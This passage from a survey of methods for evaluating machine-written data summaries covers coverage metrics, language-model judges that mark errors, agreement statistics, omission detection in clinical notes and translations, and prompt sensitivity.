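If the reference mentions the fourth-quarter peak, the third-quarter low and the overall rise, and a caption mentions only the low, recall is 1/3, precision is 1 and coverage is 0.5. If the caption adds two correct facts that aren't in the reference, coverage drops to 0.33. The models, which scored 0.25 to 0.34, therefore didn't necessarily leave out two-thirds or more of the important content. Coverage correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.79, but it depends on the reference. Coverage fell when Wang and colleagues used as references 43 descriptions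 by the charts' own authors, who tended to emphasise the advantages of their methods.

Lim and colleagues' Visual Consistency Score needs no reference text. A language model writes code to redraw the chart from the caption alone, and an image network measures how similar the two charts look. A caption that omits the peak should produce a visibly different chart. The score agreed with human preferences more often than BERTScore and the other automatic scores in their test. However, the score effectively requires a caption to include every value. The analyst's sentence about the revenue table gives only two of the four figures, so the redrawn chart would have to omit or invent the other two bars. Wang and colleagues object that real descriptions rarely contain enough detail to redraw a chart.

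What a description should include also depends on whether the reader can see the chart. Another of ChartFI's scores, informativeness, weights statements about axes and layout roughly a sixth as heavily as statistics, because sighted readers can see the layout. Blind readers can't, and according to Tang and colleagues, they disagree among themselves about how useful such statements are.

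## Language models as judges of data summaries

A language model can check a summary against its data without special training, by scoring the summary or marking the wrong words in it. The scores rank summarization systems almost as people do, but the marked words only loosely match those marked by human annotators. In tests on clinical notes, language-model judges missed most omissions.

### Scores and marked errors

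A score-giving judge receives the data, the text and a criterion, such as whether the text contains only information from the table. It returns a number, for example from 1 to 7. These scores make it easy to compare systems, but a developer can't tell from a score of 5 which figure to correct. A span-marking judge instead returns a list of errors, each with the exact words, a category and a reason.

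Kasner and colleagues used a typical span-marking prompt. It asks the model to find the errors in a text and lists six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. It also gives an example of each category and some hints, such as to mark the whole fact instead of one word, skip doubtful cases, ignore subjective statements and accept rounded temperatures. The data and the text come last. For the revenue table and the analyst's sentence with 90 in place of 70, a judge might return this (invented) output:

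```
{"annotations": [
  {"reason": "The table gives fourth-quarter revenue as 70 million.",
   "text": "90 million",
   "annotation_type": 0}
]}
```

Type 0, the first category, is a contradiction. A program searches the sentence for "90 million" and highlights it. The word "sharply" should get no mark, because the hints exclude subjective wording. The reason comes first so that the model has to justify a mark before it chooses the words to mark. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek had the impression that this made the marks more precise, but the later study found little difference when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

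Asking a model judge to quote the words it marks as errors is safer than asking for their position in the text. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four models for both, and at least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted words. The format has otherwise changed little. Song and colleagues used it in August 2026 with GPT-5.1 and four categories: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other.

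### Comparing two sets of marks

Two annotators can notice the same error but mark different words. Kasner and colleagues therefore used a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping characters:

precision = average, over the judge's spans, of characters shared with a human span / characters in the judge's span

recall = average, over the human spans, of characters shared with a judge's span / characters in the human span

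Suppose a person marks "90 million" and the judge marks "to 90 million in the fourth". The first span has 10 characters and the second has 27. Precision is 10/27, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.54, although both annotators found the only error. In the standard version, spans must also have the same category, so F1 would drop to 0 if the judge had labeled the error as misleading and the person had not.

The study also reports gamma, which pairs up the spans in the way that fits best, measures how far the pairs differ in position and category, and corrects for chance. A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is roughly what chance would produce, and the score can be negative. Unlike F1, gamma gives some credit to marks that are close together but don't overlap. It is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, so it leaves out every text that at least one of them considered free of errors.

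### Six judges on 1,200 texts

Kasner and colleagues downloaded new data on weather, mobile phones and football matches, and had four language models describe it in texts of about five sentences. They then compared six judges with crowdworkers on 1,200 of these texts. To qualify, the crowdworkers had to mark five texts and match the researchers' own marks with an F1 of at least 0.5. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed and 45 of those took part.

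The table shows each judge's agreement with the crowdworkers. The last row shows how well seven of the researchers agreed with each other on 12 texts.

| Judge | F1 | F1, ignoring categories | Gamma | Texts with no error marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 44% |
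| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Researchers among themselves | 0.44 | – | 0.40 | – |

The researchers describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. On average, 39% of each span that o3-mini, the best judge, marked overlapped with a crowdworker's span in the same category, and o3-mini covered 29% of each span the crowdworkers marked. The top three judges mostly agreed with crowdworkers as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, since the researchers agreed with each other considerably better.

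The judges also differed widely in how often they reported errors. GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the texts, the crowdworkers in 71% and DeepSeek-R1 in 56%.

Agreement improves when the marks are added up over many texts. In Kasner and Dušek's earlier comparison, crowdworkers and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as wrong but agreed on only about 6%. Their error counts correlated weakly for single words, better for whole texts and best for averages over a type of data. Pairs of human annotators showed the same pattern.

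### Whether the marks were right

The researchers reviewed 108 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, because disagreement alone doesn't show who was wrong. They judged 52 marks correct, 14 partly correct and 26 wrong. In another 13, the model had found a real error but put it in the wrong category, and the researchers couldn't decide on the last three. Gemini had 12 correct marks out of 18, DeepSeek-R1 had 11 and GPT-4o had five. As a group, the models did about as well as the crowdworkers, who had 49 correct marks out of 108.

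The researchers sampled the same number of marks from each category for every model, so rare and vague categories such as "other" counted as much as contradictions. These figures therefore don't estimate how often a mark is right in ordinary use. With 18 marks per model, small differences between models also mean little.

The wrong marks had several causes. Some judges flagged rounded values as misleading. Others misread the data, for example by reporting no wind speed measurements when there were some. In one case, a judge marked a statement about a match's duration but gave the reason that it "aligns with the data".

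The clearest advantage of language-model judges is their low cost. Crowdworkers cost about 50 cents and took just over two minutes per text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about one cent and took nine seconds, while o3-mini cost less than half a cent and took 22 seconds.

### People and models on the same scale

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which crowdworkers and four language models rated the outputs of data-to-text systems using the same instructions. The models were o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each output described two to seven facts in English or Spanish. The judges scored it from 1 to 7 on grammar, fluency, whether it contained all the information in the table, and whether it contained only that information.

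For the six English systems that took part throughout, the Spearman correlation between people's and models' rankings was 0.94 for omissions, additions and fluency, and 0.89 for grammar. With six systems and no ties, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent systems. For individual English texts, most correlations were between 0.4 and 0.5. The models agreed with people better than BLEU and BERTScore did. These two metrics ranked the six systems identically and followed grammar and fluency more closely than accuracy.

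The models scored leniently, often giving the maximum of 7, which makes good systems hard to tell apart. For additions, the models' average scores for the four best systems were all between 6.73 and 6.83, while people's averages ranged from 5.24 to 5.66.

The models also ranked the output of RDFpyrealb, a rule-based system with the lowest fluency ratings, higher than people did. They ranked human-written WebNLG texts third of eight for completeness, while people ranked them sixth. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward wording lowered people's ratings of content. The models' ranking may be more accurate here, since the WebNLG texts were written to express every fact and RDFpyrealb rarely omits any.

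The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well on English omissions and additions (Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 and 0.67), partly because the organisers had removed workers who agreed poorly with the rest. Agreement was higher for Spanish (0.84 and 0.85), but the organisers acknowledge that some of those workers may have used language models.

### Asking what is missing

Span marking works poorly for omissions because a missing value leaves no words to mark. Judges that give a score can lower it when a value is missing, but most of the detailed evidence on whether they do concerns summaries of conversations, medical records and other texts, not tables.

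*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. It measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

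The researchers' explanation is that a question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. A version with separate steps detected 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. If 10 notes in 100 were incomplete, the single prompt would detect about four of them and wrongly flag five or six of the complete notes.

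A table is already a list of facts, so a developer could skip the listing step and ask the model questions such as "Does the text give third-quarter revenue?" But like the entailment check, this would work directly only for tasks where the summary must include every record.

*OmitEHR* detects omissions in summaries of hospital records by learning which sentences clinicians tend to include in their own summaries, then reporting the likely ones that a generated summary doesn't cover. This costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model judge every sentence in the record. Developers could try the same with professional match reports, although a detector trained this way would also overlook whatever the writers usually leave out.

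### Measuring coverage for a particular question

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, decide what matters by starting from a user's question. Given some source texts and an answer, their score is:

comprehensiveness = relevant facts covered / (relevant facts covered + relevant facts missing)

The sentence that gives only first- and fourth-quarter revenue would score 2/4 if the user asked for revenue in every quarter. If the user asked whether revenue ever fell below 35 million, only the third quarter would be relevant and the score would be 0.

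They compared three ways of finding the facts, all of which use language models:

- **Entailment.** The model splits the answer and the sources into short statements, removes irrelevant ones, and checks which statements follow from which. With 10 statements in the answer and 50 in the sources, this takes 3,450 comparisons.
- **Questions.** The model writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text separately and compares the answers. It compared measurements in different units so poorly that the researchers gave it a conversion tool.
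- **One prompt.** The model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

The researchers checked 50 outputs from each method by hand. The single prompt was fully correct in 88% of cases, the question method in 66% and the entailment method in 48%. However, the single prompt's accuracy varied more with the choice of model, and on long sources it sometimes reported a fact as missing because the answer worded it differently.

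The single prompt was tested on a very different task from the clinical ones, which may explain why its success seems to conflict with the clinical results. Its test used sources that contradicted each other and answers that often gave only one side. Noticing that an answer omits a conflicting claim is probably easier than finding one lost detail in a long clinical note. The scores also depend on the method. The same answers from gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.71 when scored with questions and 0.83 with the single prompt, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of information covered.

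### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a method that doesn't ask a model for a verdict at all. They change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable the summary becomes. For a summary of T tokens, the calculation is:

L(summary | source) = (1/T) × sum of log P(token | source, earlier tokens)

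dependence = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | changed source)

Suppose someone changes third-quarter revenue in the table from 30 to 45 million. The analyst's sentence, which gives 30 million, should become much less probable. The probability of a sentence that mentions only the first and fourth quarters should hardly change, and such a small change suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three replacement values makes the result less sensitive to the choice of replacement.

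The November 2026 study used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a particular fact that the other had lost, for example by saying "a large share" of schools instead of "nearly three quarters". The method's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment network, reached 0.64. With a single replacement value, the method did best on quantities, at 0.89, though there were only 20 of them.

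Much of this signal came from wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the fact without changing its meaning, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method might work better on tables, because replacing a number is easier than rewriting a sentence and involves less wording that could interfere, but the study didn't test this. Someone also has to choose which facts to test, and the method needs the model's probability for every token in the summary, which some commercial services don't provide. In a long summary, a single fact affects only a few of the T tokens, so the average may barely change.

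The closest work on tables is by Yang and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check responses for wrongly cited and omitted values. The response it was checking could influence its judgment and cause it to miss errors, so they also gave it the correct answer to the question. A summary has no single correct answer that could be provided in the same way. Yang and colleagues also trained a much smaller checker, with 4 billion parameters, which reached an average F1 of 78%.

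### Omissions in translations

Almaghout and colleagues' October 2026 study compared professional annotators with four models, including Qwen3.5-397B, released in 2026, at marking errors in German and English translations. The table shows F1 for three types of error. Two marks of the same type count as a match if they overlap at all.

| Annotators compared | Mistranslation | Addition | Omission |
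|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with people | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B with people | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with people | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with people | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Agreement on omissions was poor for both people and models. People agreed on omissions about as well as on mistranslations, but three of the four models did much worse on omissions. On a second set of translations into 14 languages and regional variants, F1 for missing content was 0.20 between people and 0.07 to 0.15 between models and people. In an earlier experiment cited in the clinical study, physicians likewise caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Models therefore seem to have more trouble with omissions than people do.

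The newest model was not the best judge, but Almaghout and colleagues had turned off its step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. In Kasner and colleagues' study, reasoning models were generally better judges.

### Shared blind spots

If similar models write and judge a summary, they may make the same mistakes. Models also tend to favour their own outputs, so Kasner and Dušek left GPT-4 out of the writers they compared. In the later study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged a set of texts that they had partly written, and they agreed least with the crowdworkers. General leniency can't explain the low agreement, since both marked errors in more than 90% of the texts.

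Using a judge from another company doesn't always help. In the translation study, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators consistently scored these zero, as the instructions required. Models from four developers had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was correct. Adding more models to a panel would not have revealed the problem.

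### Sensitivity to the prompt

Kasner and colleagues tested five prompts on 84 texts that they had annotated themselves. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 marked 2.4 errors per text and had an F1 of 0.20. Without the detailed guidelines, it marked 3.4 errors per text and F1 fell to 0.11. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it marked only 0.8 errors per text and F1 was 0.09, because its reasoning often led it to leave out real errors. Five solved examples raised F1 to 0.25. The same changes affected DeepSeek-R1 much less. Its F1 stayed between 0.20 and 0.25, and it did slightly worse with the examples.

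The same model can flag four times as many errors in the same texts with one prompt as with another. This is a bigger problem for readers comparing error rates across studies than for a developer comparing systems with one fixed prompt. Written guidelines also seem to make different models' ratings more consistent. In the clinical study, two models graded the severity of omissions without a rubric, and their grades barely agreed (Cohen's kappa 0.18). Two other models given a written rubric reached 0.66, though they graded a different set of items.

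### The limits of human labels

A judge can't score much higher than the reliability of the labels used to test it. Fewer than half of the sampled crowdworker marks were fully correct, so even a perfect judge would appear mediocre. Even the models' correct marks had only 24% character overlap with crowdworkers' marks of the same category. Low agreement therefore understates the models' accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are good judges.

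Almaghout and colleagues warn that when human annotations are unreliable, a model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other isn't necessarily a substitute for a careful annotator. For translations into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation hardly agreed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers suggest using such differences in the model's agreement to find annotation rounds that need checking.

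Planted errors avoid the problem because the researchers know the right answer, but omissions are hard to plant. In the clinical study, 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed a check by a panel of models, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.
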